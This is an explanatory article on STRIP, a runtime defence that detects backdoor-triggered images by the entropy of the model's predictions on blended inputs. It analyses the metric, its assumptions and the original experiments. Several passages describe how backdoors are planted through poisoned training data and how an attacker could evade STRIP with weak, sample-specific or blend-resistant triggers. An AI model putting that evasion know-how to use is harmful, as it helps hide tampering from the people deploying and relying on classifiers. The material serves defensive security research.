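# STRIP: detecting backdoor-triggered inputs by the entropy of blended predictions

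## Backdoored models and the task of a runtime detector

STRIP, short for STRong Intentional Perturbation, is a test for one kind of tampering with image classifiers. The tampering is a backdoor: behaviour that an attacker hides in a trained model and that appears only when a trigger is present, for instance a small square in the corner of a picture. STRIP runs while the model is in use. It mixes each incoming image with other, harmless images, feeds the mixtures to the model and raises an alarm if the model stays confident throughout. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, a paper for the Annual Computer Security Applications Conference (ACSAC) of December 2019, asked whether backdoor attacks have a built-in weakness that a victim can easily exploit. Their answer was the trigger's own strength. An attacker wants a trigger that works on any image at all, and a trigger that overrides every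 image ought also to override whatever a defender mixes in. (They write "trojan" for what many other researchers call a backdoor.)

The classifiers in question are neural networks. Such a network takes an input x, say the pixels of a photograph, and computes a raw score aᵢ for each of M possible classes. A last step, the softmax function, turns the scores into probabilities:

yᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / (exp(a₁) + … + exp(a_M))

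The softmax output is a set of positive numbers, one for each class, that add up to 1. The model predicts the class with the largest number. Two images can get the same prediction from very different softmax outputs. For example, a model may assign 0.99 to "stop sign" for one photograph and 0.40 for another, with the remaining 0.60 spread thinly over other signs. STRIP uses this difference.

Training adjusts the network's internal weights to shrink the gap between its predictions and the labels in a large collection of examples. Whoever supplies the labels therefore decides what counts as a correct answer.

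### A backdoor in a digit reader

Training a large network takes a lot of computing power, so many users send the job to a cloud provider or download a finished model. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, showed that a dishonest provider can exploit these users' trust by poisoning the training set. The provider adds a trigger to some of the training images, changes the labels of those images, and then trains the network in the usual way.

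Gao and colleagues used the same recipe for the example with which they introduce STRIP. They worked with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels. Playing the attacker, they took 600 training digits, stamped a small square in the bottom-right corner of each and relabelled all of them as 7. The square covers nine pixels, or 1.15% of the image. Then they trained a small network on the stamped digits together with the clean ones. The finished model read clean digits correctly 98.86% of the time. When the square was present it answered 7 in 99.86% of cases, whatever the digit. (How thin the poison was is a little unclear. Gao and colleagues give the training set as 50,000 digits, of which 600 would be 1.2%, but they then count only 44,000 clean ones.)

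This works because the square is the only feature that all the relabelled digits share. The shape of a 3 doesn't help the network learn to label it 7, since thousands of other 3s are labelled 3, so training reduces the error most easily by linking the square to the answer 7. Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer of their backdoored digit classifiers that respond specifically to the trigger. In a larger network for traffic signs, they found no such filters, but three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer fired only when the trigger was present.

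The target class is the class that the attacker wants the model to output, which is 7 in the MNIST example. A 3 with the square on it is a triggered input, and its source class is 3, the true class of the digit beneath the trigger. An input without the trigger is a clean input. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. For the square, it is 99.86%.

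Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Backdoors*, write down the ideal that an attacker aims at. Let F be the honest model, G the backdoored one, and T the operation that adds the trigger. Then G(x) = F(x) for every clean input x, while G(T(x)) = R, where R is whatever result the attacker has chosen. For a trigger that sits on the image like a sticker, T has a simple form:

T(x) = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

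Here p is the trigger pattern, m is a mask with a 1 at each pixel that the trigger covers and a 0 everywhere else, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. For the MNIST square, m contains nine ones and 775 zeros. Li and colleagues also list colour filters over the whole picture as triggers, and a pair of black-framed glasses can serve as a trigger for a face recognition system.

Backdoor attacks can work outside the laboratory because the trigger can be a physical object. Gu and colleagues photographed a stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it, and their backdoored sign detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A backdoor attacker picks a convenient trigger first and then makes the model respond to it. This differs from the better-known adversarial example, which is usually a change that an attacker computes for one particular input to fool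 a model they did not build.

### Why an accuracy test misses the backdoor

Testing a stranger's model on labelled data the stranger has never seen does not reveal a backdoor, because those images carry no trigger, and without the trigger the backdoored model behaves like an honestly trained one. Gu and colleagues assume a user who runs this test and accepts the model only if its accuracy reaches some target. They planted 90 single-target backdoors in digit classifiers, one for each pair of true digit and false answer. The error on clean digits was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of an honestly trained network, and for some backdoors it was slightly lower. Gao and colleagues' backdoored model scored higher on clean digits than an honestly trained network, which scored 98.62%, so a buyer who compared the two on accuracy would have preferred the one with the backdoor.

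The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) contrasts backdoors with availability poisoning, in which the attacker tries to make the model useless on all inputs. Unlike a backdoor, availability poisoning is usually easy to notice because it worsens the performance metrics that operators already monitor.

The user could add triggered images to the test only if they knew the trigger, which can have any shape, colour, size and position. An attacker also will not share the poisoned part of the training data.

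### Inspecting the model or inspecting its inputs

That leaves a defender two places to look. One is the model itself, which can be inspected before anyone relies on it. This was the aim of TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main techniques. Weight analysis searches the model's parameters for statistical oddities. It is fast, but on large and complex networks the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to a pattern that sets off the backdoor. It did best in the programme's competitive rounds but needs far more computation. For each class, Neural Cleanse, an early method of this type, estimates the smallest change that would push every input into that class.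 A class that needs a suspiciously small change is probably a target class. The running time grows with the number of classes, and a later review of the field, *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020), puts it at several days for some models.

A defender can also check the inputs once the model is in use. A runtime detector judges one input at a time, without trying to determine what is inside the model. The system can discard a flagged input or call in a human, but the backdoor remains in the model.

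Opinions differ on whether model inspection or runtime detection is the better choice. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) favours model inspection because a user only has to do it once, but grants that it often takes expertise or heavy computing. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) notes that defenders often lack the data or computing resources to repair a model, and so turn to methods that work at inference time. Both points are fair, and they apply to different users. Someone who outsourced the training because they lacked hardware and skill is poorly equipped to carry out a demanding inspection of the returned model.

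Before deployment, the trigger is secret, so an inspector must guess it or infer it from the weights. To use the backdoor, however, the attacker has to present the trigger to the model, and the defender can then examine an input that contains it. A runtime check can also help against tampering after deployment. The 2020 review by Gao and colleagues describes attacks that flip bits of a deployed model's weights in memory, which earlier inspection could not have caught.

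The drawback is that the detector must check every query, including clean ones. *SpecGuard* (2026), which concerns language models, argues that even a strong detector is hard to deploy if it adds an extra pass through the model for each query. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations use runtime filtering as one layer among several, alongside checks on where data and models come from.

### What the attacker and the defender can do

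Gao and colleagues assume that the attacker has full access to the training data and the model's architecture, and chooses the trigger's pattern, size and location. The only constraint is that the returned model must be about as accurate on clean inputs as one without a backdoor, or the user will reject it. Such an attacker can also train the model with a known defence in mind, which matters a good deal for STRIP.

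The defender has much less to work with. They can run the deployed model on any input and read the softmax output, without needing access to the model's internals. They also have a small set of samples known to be free of triggers, called the held-out clean set. They have no triggered samples and do not know what the trigger looks like, or whether the model has a backdoor at all. These limits rule out several other defences. Activation clustering, for example, groups the training samples by the activity they cause inside the network, so a defender who never sees the poisoned samples cannot use it.

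Assuming a held-out clean set is very realistic when a user supplies the training data and pays a provider to do the computing, because the user can keep some of the data back. Such a set is harder to obtain in collaborative learning, where many participants train one model together and each keeps their own data, as the 2020 review points out.

Gao and colleagues designed STRIP for input-agnostic triggers, which work on inputs of every class, as the square in the MNIST example does. Their threat model excludes source-specific triggers, which work only on inputs from source classes the attacker chooses. Li and colleagues call a backdoor with such a trigger a partial backdoor. Suppose the attacker wants the square to turn 1s and 2s into 7s and to leave all other digits alone. If the attacker stamps and relabels only 1s and 2s, the network will tend to learn the simpler rule that the square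 always means 7. So the attacker also stamps the square on some of the other digits and keeps their correct labels. To fit this data, the network has to learn to answer 7 only when the square appears on a 1 or a 2.

### Counting the errors

A detector can make two kinds of error. It can let through an input that carries the trigger, which Gao and colleagues call a false acceptance, or it can flag a clean input, which they call a false rejection.

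| | Detector flags the input | Detector lets the input through |
|---|---|---|
| Clean input | False rejection | Correct |
| Triggered input | Correct | False acceptance: a missed attack |

The false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of clean inputs that the detector flags. The false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of triggered inputs that it fails to flag, so it measures missed attacks, although the name makes many people think of false alarms. Later papers often call the FRR the false positive rate, and some report the detection rate for triggered inputs, which is 100% minus the FAR.

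A stricter detector misses fewer triggered inputs but rejects more clean ones. A defender can estimate the FRR from the held-out clean set alone and set the detector to a chosen rate, such as 1%. The defender can't measure the FAR, because that requires triggered inputs. Every FAR in the literature on STRIP comes from researchers who planted the backdoor themselves, so a user who adopts the method has to trust that the unknown trigger resembles the ones those researchers tried.

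Low error rates can still produce many false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are triggered, a detector with an FRR and a FAR of 1% each catches 99 of the 100 attacks but also flags 99 of the 9,900 clean inputs. Half of its alarms are then false, and all of them would be if the model had no backdoor.

Many later comparisons instead report a single number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of triggered inputs caught against the share of clean inputs flagged as the detector moves from lenient to strict. The area under it is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen triggered input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counted as half. A perfect detector reaches 100%, and random guessing gives 50%. A value well below 50% means that the detector tends to score triggered inputs as less suspicious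 than clean ones.

AUROC doesn't require researchers to choose a cut-off, which makes it convenient for comparing methods but also makes them look somewhat better than they are. For example, a detector that ranks 90% of triggered inputs as more suspicious than any clean input, and cannot distinguish the other 10% from clean ones, has an AUROC of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 95%. At an FRR of 1%, it misses 9.9% of the attacks, and an attacker who learns which triggered inputs it cannot distinguish from clean ones can send only those.

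## How STRIP scores an input

STRIP gives each input an entropy score, H, and flags the input if H is below a threshold. A low score means that the model stayed confident across the mixtures. The defender sets the threshold beforehand, using the scores of clean images.

### The procedure

Gao and colleagues set the method out as a short algorithm. For one incoming image x, the defender's system does the following:

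1. Make N copies of x.
2. For each copy, draw one image at random from the held-out clean set. This image is the overlay.
3. Superimpose the overlay on the copy. The result is a blend, and there are N of them.
4. Run the model on the N blends and record the softmax output for each. The model also classifies x itself in the usual way.
5. Compute the Shannon entropy of each of the N outputs, which measures how unsure the model is about that blend.
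6. Average the N entropies to get H.
7. Flag x if H is at or below the threshold. Otherwise, accept the model's prediction for x.

STRIP uses the blends only to check the input, and the system acts on the model's prediction for the unmixed image. In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues used 100 blends per input.

Gao and colleagues tested blending on the backdoored digit reader, which outputs 7 whenever a small square is present. They blended a clean image of an 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, and the model's prediction changed from blend to blend. When they stamped the square on the same 8 and blended it with the same four digits, the model predicted 7 every time. They repeated the trial with a 7, a 0 and a 3, using 1,000 random overlays for each. The predictions for the clean digits varied, while those for the stamped digits were always 7.

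This is because every blend contains x, so if x carries the trigger, every blend does too, while the rest of the picture changes each time. A clean model's prediction depends on the whole picture, and an 8 with a 3 drawn over it is hard to read as either. In the backdoored model, the trigger square overrides both digits.

STRIP doesn't use the true class of either the input or the overlay, so the held-out images need no labels. It also doesn't choose overlays by class, so with ten equally common classes, about one overlay in ten belongs to the same class as the input. Overlaying one 8 on another may well leave the model confident, which slightly lowers a clean input's score. This does little harm, because the clean images the defender uses to set the threshold go through the same random draws.

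### Adding two images together

"Superimpose" can mean several things, and the differences affect how much of the trigger is left. Gao and colleagues call their operation a linear blend and name a function for it, addWeighted, from the image-processing library OpenCV. They do not state the weights they gave it. The function computes each pixel of the result as

blend = α · x + β · t + γ

where x is the pixel of the incoming image, t is the pixel of the overlay, α and β are the weights, and γ is a constant that brightens or darkens the whole picture. OpenCV's own tutorial uses weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and sets γ to zero.

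Suppose the trigger is a white square in the corner of the image, with pixel values of 255, the maximum in an 8-bit image. MNIST digits have a black background, so the corner pixels of the other image in the blend are usually 0. If both weights are 1, the blend is the sum of the two images and the square stays at 255. If both are 0.5, the blend is the average and the square drops to about 128, so the model has to recognise the trigger at half the brightness it was trained on.

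In photographs the overlay is rarely black in the corner, so a plain sum often exceeds 255. OpenCV caps such a sum at 255, so 250 plus 10 gives 255. Its documentation contrasts this with the numerical library NumPy, where 8-bit values start again from zero after 255, so the same sum gives 4. A white trigger pixel therefore stays white in OpenCV however bright the overlay is, but in NumPy an overlay pixel of 10 would turn it almost black. If the program stores pixels as decimals between 0 and 1, there may be no cap, and the sum can leave the range of values on which the model was trained.

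The trigger's colour also affects how well it survives blending. A black trigger's pixels are all zero, so a plain sum shows only the overlay at those positions, and the trigger disappears wherever the overlay is bright. Averaging preserves a black trigger better, leaving a patch that is darker than it would otherwise be.

Later researchers have mostly tested STRIP through software libraries with different settings, so two papers that report results for "STRIP" may have run somewhat different tests. The documentation for the *input_filtering* module in TrojanZoo, a toolkit of backdoor attacks and defences, lists a default blending parameter of 0.5, 64 overlays per input and a false rejection rate of 5%. In another toolkit, BackdoorBench, *detection_infer.strip* uses the smallest and largest entropy among clean images as thresholds. Gao and colleagues' rule has only a lower threshold, and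 an unusually high entropy counts as a sign that the input is clean.

### The entropy formulas

Shannon entropy measures how evenly a set of probabilities spreads over the possible outcomes. For blend number n, let yₙ,ᵢ be the probability that the model assigns to class i. With M classes, the entropy of that blend's output is

Hₙ = −Σᵢ yₙ,ᵢ log₂ yₙ,ᵢ

where the sum runs over i from 1 to M and a class with probability 0 contributes nothing. (Gao and colleagues write yᵢ, without the index for the blend. *SpeechGuard* (2026), which adapts STRIP to speech recognition, includes the index, and this makes it easier to see that each blend has its own set of probabilities.) The entropy score of the input is the average over the N blends:

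H = (1/N) Σₙ Hₙ

The logarithm has base 2, so entropy is measured in bits. Entropy is 0 bits when the model puts all its probability on one class and reaches its maximum, log₂ M, when the model gives every class the same probability. The maximum is 2 bits for four classes, 3.32 bits for the ten digits and 5.43 bits for the 43 classes of GTSRB, a German traffic sign dataset on which Gao and colleagues also tested STRIP. Since H is an average of such entropies, it can't exceed log₂ M either.

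The higher the sum of the entropies, the less suspicious the input. Gao and colleagues say that the sum stands for the chance that the input carries a trigger, but it moves in the opposite direction and is not a probability. An H of 0.1 can be interpreted only by comparing it with the scores that clean images get from the same model.

The unit of entropy can also differ between papers. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026), a study of backdoors in spiking neural networks (which process their input as a sequence of pulses over time), computes the entropy with the natural logarithm, so its scores are in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits. Changing the unit multiplies every score by the same factor, which doesn't change the order of the inputs, but a threshold in bits has to be converted before it can be used with scores in nats.

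Some published STRIP scores cannot come from this formula. The supplement to *LIRA* (2021), a paper on a backdoor attack with learned triggers, plots STRIP entropies for GTSRB on an axis that runs from 10 to 16, but an average of softmax entropies over 43 classes cannot exceed 5.43 bits. The plotted values may be sums, or they may come from applying the entropy formula to outputs that do not add up to 1. Either quantity could still separate clean from triggered inputs, but neither is the H that Gao and colleagues defined.

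### Confidence and agreement

H is the model's average uncertainty about a single blend. The formula takes the entropy of the model's output for each blend separately and then averages these entropies, without comparing the outputs for different blends. H therefore doesn't measure how random the predicted classes are, although Gao and colleagues describe it that way and their examples with digits compare predicted classes.

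Suppose a model with four classes assigns a blend the probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The first class contributes 0.97 × 0.044, or about 0.04 bits, and each of the others contributes 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.07 bits. The total entropy is 0.24 bits. If the probabilities are more evenly spread, at 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 1.69 bits.

The table covers an input with four blends, where the model produces one of the two kinds of output on each. The second column is STRIP's score. The third is the entropy of the average of the four outputs, taken class by class. The last ignores the model's probabilities and is the entropy of how often each class is predicted across the four blends.

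| Outputs on the four blends | Average entropy (H) | Entropy of the average output | Entropy of the predicted classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 for the same class every time | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 0.97 for a different class each time | 0.24 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 in the same order every time | 1.69 | 1.69 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, moved along by one class each time | 1.69 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

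A strong trigger should produce something like the top row, and a clean input should ideally produce something like the bottom row. In the two middle rows, H doesn't reflect how much the predicted class varies. In one, the model is 97% sure of a different class each time, yet H is exactly as low as for the strong trigger. With a threshold of 0.5 bits, for example, STRIP would flag this input. In the other, the model leans towards the same class every time without being sure of it. Gao and colleagues regard an unchanging prediction as the mark of a triggered input, but H is high, so STRIP would accept this one.

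There is some evidence that confident disagreement occurs in practice. In Gao and colleagues' two MNIST experiments, clean digits had an average score of just under 0.2 bits, below the 0.24 bits in the example and far below the limit of 3.32. The model's predictions for blends of two clean digits were therefore close to certain on average. Yet in the trial with 1,000 overlays, the predictions for clean digits did vary. The model probably often classified a blend confidently as one of its two digits, with the choice depending on the overlay. (The average could also hide a mixture. If the model gave two digits equal probability on 20 blends out of 100 and was certain on the other 80, H would be 0.2.) STRIP could still tell most stamped digits from clean ones because the stamped digits scored even lower, but the score didn't capture most of the variety in the predictions.

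Scores were higher on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Clean images averaged 0.97 bits in one experiment and 1.11 in another, so their scores were further from zero than those of clean digits. The model's predictions were evidently much less certain for blended photographs than the digit model's were for blended digits.

An exact identity links the average entropy to the entropy of the average. Write ȳ for the average of the N outputs, so that ȳᵢ is the mean probability of class i across the blends. Then

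entropy(ȳ) = H + JSD(y₁, …, y_N)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much a group of probability distributions differ from one another. Its definition is

JSD(y₁, …, y_N) = (1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙ,ᵢ log₂(yₙ,ᵢ / ȳᵢ)

The identity follows from splitting the logarithm of the ratio into log₂ yₙ,ᵢ minus log₂ ȳᵢ. The first part, averaged over the blends, is −H. In the second part, averaging yₙ,ᵢ over the blends gives ȳᵢ, which leaves −Σᵢ ȳᵢ log₂ ȳᵢ, the entropy of the average output. So the divergence equals entropy(ȳ) − H. It is never negative and is zero only if the model gives the same output on every blend.

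For the four blends with confident but conflicting predictions, the entropy of the average prediction is 2.00 bits. Of this, 0.24 bits come from uncertainty about the individual blends and 1.76 bits from disagreement among them. STRIP's score includes only the 0.24 bits.

Later descriptions of STRIP don't all match the formula. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) correctly gives the score as the average entropy of the softmax outputs over N perturbed copies, and *Temporal Poisoning* averages over its 100 blends in the same way. The supplement to *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) instead describes the score as the entropy of the average prediction. *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations* (2021), which proposes a rival detector, repeats the phrase about the randomness of predicted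 labels, and one sentence wrongly says that clean images score lower than triggered ones.

STRIP could instead use the entropy of the average output, which is never lower than H. This would lift clean digits further from zero whenever the model confidently changed its answer between blends, but it would also react more strongly when a trigger occasionally fails. Suppose the model is certain of the target class on nine blends, but on the tenth the overlay changes the prediction and the model is certain of another class. H is 0, so STRIP flags the input. The average output is 0.9 for the target class and 0.1 for the other, which has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so a detector that used this score might not flag it.

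When overlays are drawn independently, the average entropy H is a mean of N independent measurements, so using fewer blends makes it noisier without biasing it. The entropy of the average output tends to be too low when N is small, because a few blends can't show the full range of the model's answers. This favours H for a detector that has to run on every query.

Computing H requires the full softmax output. If an online service returns only a label, a user can still count the predicted classes, as in the last column of the table, but cannot run STRIP as originally defined.

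Because H measures confidence, anything that changes a model's general confidence also changes H, even if no prediction changes. For example, if we halve all the raw scores behind the earlier output of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 before applying softmax, the model still predicts the same class, now with a probability of 0.77, but the entropy rises from 0.24 to 1.15 bits.

Certain training methods have a similar effect. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) ran STRIP on models trained for group robustness, meaning good accuracy on small subgroups of the data as well as on the majority. These methods rely on strong regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. Across three runs, none of the thresholds tried caught the triggered inputs without also catching clean ones. The paper suggests that the regularisation contributes to this by making the models less confident, so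 entropy is high for all kinds of input. If that is right, STRIP fails on such models even when the attacker has done nothing to hide the trigger.

### The assumptions behind the score

For STRIP to work, triggered inputs must score lower than clean ones, and the defender must know roughly what score separates them. STRIP therefore relies on the assumptions that the trigger survives blending, that it outweighs the content of both images, that blends of clean inputs leave the model uncertain, and that the defender has clean data.

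Whether the trigger survives depends on how blending changes its pixels. *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations* notes that superimposing a whole image inevitably mixes the trigger with other pixels, though a trigger of normal strength may still work. A faint trigger is more easily lost. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2019), which extends STRIP to text and audio, states that a triggered input is insensitive to perturbation as long as the trigger is preserved. Its method for text replaces some of the words, which can remove the trigger word altogether.

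A high attack success rate doesn't guarantee that STRIP will detect a trigger, because researchers measure that rate on ordinary triggered inputs, while STRIP depends on how often the trigger works on blends. For example, a trigger might succeed on 99% of ordinary images but only 60% of blends. If the model is certain of the target class on those 60% and evenly split between two classes on the rest, H is 0.4 bits, about twice the score of a typical clean digit in Gao and colleagues' MNIST experiments. An attacker can deliberately weaken a trigger to raise H. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) describes such triggers, which lose their effect quickly as the perturbation grows and have entropies similar to those of clean inputs.

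A trigger can also survive blending intact and still fail to determine the prediction. A blend shows parts of two objects, and the trigger has to override both. An input-agnostic trigger should do this, but a source-specific one may not. If the square turns only 1s and 2s into 7s, the model may no longer recognize a stamped 1 after a 5 is blended into it, and then the square has no effect.

Li, Li and colleagues argue that STRIP, like most defences of the time, relies on every triggered input containing the same trigger. They designed an attack that computes a separate, invisible noise pattern for each image. Blending adds a second image, which the pattern was not computed for. An attacker who controls training can also target STRIP directly by training the model to make uncertain predictions on blends of triggered inputs while still responding to the trigger on unblended ones.

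STRIP also needs the trigger to make the model predict the target class with high confidence. If the trigger makes the target class the most likely one on every blend but only with a probability of 0.5, the attack succeeds each time and H stays high. The group-robust models are a problem for STRIP because their low confidence affects triggered inputs as much as clean ones.

STRIP assumes that the model will be unsure about blends of clean inputs. Training sets don't normally contain such blends, and ordinary training doesn't force a network to be unsure about them. The MNIST scores suggest that the model is often confident. A bold, high-contrast input may dominate nearly every blend, so the model keeps recognising it with confidence. If the input is faint, the model may instead confidently recognise a different overlay each time. In both cases, a clean image would get a low entropy score.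 With only two classes, entropy can never exceed 1 bit, which leaves less room to separate clean inputs from triggered ones.

When clean inputs score low, the immediate effect is false alarms. But a defender who has fixed the false rejection rate at, say, 1% will lower the threshold, and more triggered inputs will then score above it. So overconfidence on clean blends can also cause missed attacks. An attacker might train the model to be overconfident on clean blends on purpose, since lowering the clean scores closes the gap just as well as raising the triggered scores.

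The defender uses the held-out clean set both as a source of overlays and to estimate the threshold. A few triggered images among the overlays would pull some blends of clean inputs towards the target class, lowering clean scores slightly. Triggered images would do more harm in the threshold estimate. Suppose the defender sets the threshold at the 1st percentile of the held-out scores. If 2% of the held-out images secretly carry the trigger and have the lowest scores, the threshold falls in the middle of the triggered group, and about half of the attacks in live use would score above it and go undetected.

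The held-out images also have to resemble the inputs the model will receive. If the defender sets the threshold with untampered, sharp daylight photographs of traffic signs and the camera later supplies dark or blurred ones, the clean scores may shift up or down, which would move the false rejection rate away from the one the defender chose.

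## The authors' experiments on images

To test how well the entropy score separates triggered from clean inputs, Gao and colleagues trained backdoored models, stamped triggers on test images and ran STRIP on them. They used MNIST and CIFAR10, and for the conference version of the paper they added the traffic signs of GTSRB. All these images are small, at 28 by 28 pixels for the digits and 32 by 32 for the rest.

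The networks were small too, because Gao and his co-authors avoided complicated architectures to save computing time. The digit reader had two convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, followed by two ordinary ones, with 80,758 adjustable parameters. The main CIFAR10 model had eight convolutional layers and 308,394 parameters. For each trigger, the authors scored 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images, using 100 blends per image.

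On MNIST, the authors tried the nine-pixel square and a heart-shaped scribble of their own, stretched over the whole digit. On CIFAR10, they used one small and one large trigger from an earlier attack by other researchers. They included large triggers because some rival detectors work poorly on them. SentiNet, for example, cuts out the region of an image that most influenced the prediction and pastes it onto other images to see whether their predictions change. This works only if the trigger fits into a small region. STRIP doesn't need to locate the trigger, so the trigger's size should not matter.

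### How far apart the scores were

The table gives the false acceptance rate (FAR), the share of triggered images missed, with the false rejection rate (FRR) set at 1%.

| Dataset and trigger | Attack success rate | Mean clean score (bits) | Threshold (bits) | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small square | 99.86% | 0.196 | 0.026 | 1.85% |
| MNIST, image-sized heart | 100% | 0.189 | 0.0235 | 0% |
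| CIFAR10, small trigger | 100% | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0% |
| CIFAR10, large trigger | 100% | 1.11 | 0.38 | 0% |

On CIFAR10 the clean and triggered scores did not overlap. With the small trigger, the lowest of the 2,000 clean scores was 0.029 bits and the highest triggered score was 7.74 × 10⁻⁹ bits. To get a score that low, the model must give the target class all but about two parts in ten billion of its probability on every blend. The gap was wider with the large trigger, where the highest triggered score was 0.005 bits and the lowest clean score was 0.092 bits.

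A threshold anywhere in such a gap produces no errors of either kind, which is what Gao and colleagues mean by 0% FRR and FAR on CIFAR10 and GTSRB. The 0% FRR is weaker evidence than the 0% FAR, because a threshold set just below the lowest score in a set of 2,000 clean images flags none of them, however poor the detector is. A new clean image from the same source would still have a 1 in 2,001 chance of scoring lower than all of them.

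The measured FAR is zero, but the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 0.15%. If STRIP misses a share p of triggered images, the chance of seeing no misses in 2,000 independent trials is (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.15%. At that rate, an attacker who sent 10,000 triggered images might get around 15 past the detector. The bound applies only to images of the same kind, with the same trigger and the same model.

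### The claim of less than 1%

In the abstract, Gao and his co-authors report an "overall" FAR below 1% when the FRR is 1%. In the body of the paper, they make the stronger claim that the FAR is "always less than 1%" at that FRR. Their result for the MNIST square contradicts the stronger claim. At an FRR of 1%, STRIP missed 37 of 2,000 triggered digits, or 1.85%. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1.3% to 2.5%.

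The word "overall" is easier to defend, because the average FAR across the four triggers is below 1%, even though the square's is 1.85%. Gao and colleagues give the average as 0.46% in a table comparing STRIP with other detectors, and the FAR for the other three triggers is zero. The same table lists a FAR of 5.74% and an FRR of 6.04% for SentiNet, but according to a note to the table, those figures come from other datasets, so they don't show which detector is better.

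(In a preprint of the paper, the headings FAR and FRR stand over the wrong columns of the results table. The thresholds settle which is which. Clean digits had a mean score of 0.196 and a standard deviation of 0.074, and on a normal curve with those values about 1% of scores fall below 0.026. The 1% that belongs to this threshold is therefore the FRR, and the 1.85% is the FAR.)

A defender could get the square's FAR below 1% only by rejecting more clean digits. The FAR fell to 1.1% at an FRR of 2%, and to 0.75% at an FRR of 3%. The heart's FAR was zero at an FRR of 1%, but rose to 1.5% when the FRR was cut to 0.5%. Both triggers can escape detection because clean digits have low scores. The threshold must therefore be so close to zero that a triggered digit exceeds it if the predictions are even slightly uncertain.

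Gao and his co-authors argue that most of the triggered images that STRIP misses are not dangerous, because the trigger no longer works on them. Their evidence is ten missed images from a shallow CIFAR10 model with the large trigger. Six no longer made the model predict the target class, "horse", and the model labeled three of those six correctly. In some of the images, such as one of a frog, even a person could overlook the trigger.

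The reasoning is sound for those six, since a trigger that doesn't work does no harm. But it doesn't explain the misses on MNIST. The square had an attack success rate of 99.86%, so it should fail on about three digits in 2,000, but STRIP missed 37. Unless the test digits were unusual, more than 30 of those were working attacks. In those cases, the trigger evidently worked on the plain digit but less reliably on the blends.

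### Fainter, larger and more numerous triggers

The triggers so far were opaque. Gao and his co-authors also tested triggers that were 50% to 90% transparent. At 90% transparency, the trigger supplies a tenth of each pixel's value, so the mask m in the formula for stamping a trigger on an image contains 0.1 instead of 1. If the defender blends by averaging, the trigger's share drops to a twentieth.

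Making the trigger more transparent tests the assumption that it survives blending. At 90% transparency and an FRR of 0.5%, STRIP missed only two of 2,000 triggered images, an FAR of 0.10%. This is probably because the attacker has to train the model on the faint trigger. To reach a high success rate, the model must become very sensitive to the trigger, and some of that sensitivity carries over to the blends.

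Another trigger was a picture of the cartoon cat Hello Kitty, as large as the input image, which a team at UC Berkeley had used in an attack two years earlier. Here the lowest clean score was 0.0035 bits and the highest triggered score was 0.0024. The groups still didn't overlap, but the gap was only 0.0011 bits, and each end of it depended on a single extreme image. A fresh sample of 2,000 could easily close it. The claim of zero errors of both kinds would then no longer hold, but STRIP wouldn't be much less useful in practice. A defender who accepts an FRR of 1% sets the threshold above the lowest 20 or so clean scores, so a triggered image could score a little higher than 0.0024 and still be caught.

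Attackers can also put several triggers into one model. In one test, Gao and his co-authors planted ten triggers, each with a different target class, and in another, all ten led to the same class. Such backdoors are hard to detect with *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, which looks for a class that is suspiciously easy to reach. When all ten classes are targets, none stands out. According to *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method on Deep Neural Networks* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2019), Neural Cleanse works against multiple triggers only if there are few of them, whereas STRIP works against both arrangements.

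That is to be expected, because STRIP tests each input separately, so the nine triggers absent from a picture don't directly affect the result. They could affect it indirectly if learning so many triggers made the model less certain about each one or changed how it responds to clean blends.

### Shallow and deep networks

The results also depended on the network. Gao and his co-authors trained a much simpler CIFAR10 model, with two convolutional layers and one ordinary layer, and gave it the large trigger. It classified about 70% of clean images correctly, compared with about 88% for the eight-layer model, and the trigger worked about 99% of the time. STRIP now missed some triggered images at every setting:

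| FRR | FAR, two-layer network | FAR, eight-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.45% | 0% |
| 1% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 0.9% | 0% |

They repeated the comparison on MNIST, where an eight-layer network learned the same nine-pixel square that had caused the 1.85%. At an FRR of 1%, the FAR fell to zero. At 0.5% it was 0.03%. (One miss in 2,000 would be 0.05%, so either they scored more images for this test or the figure contains a slip.)

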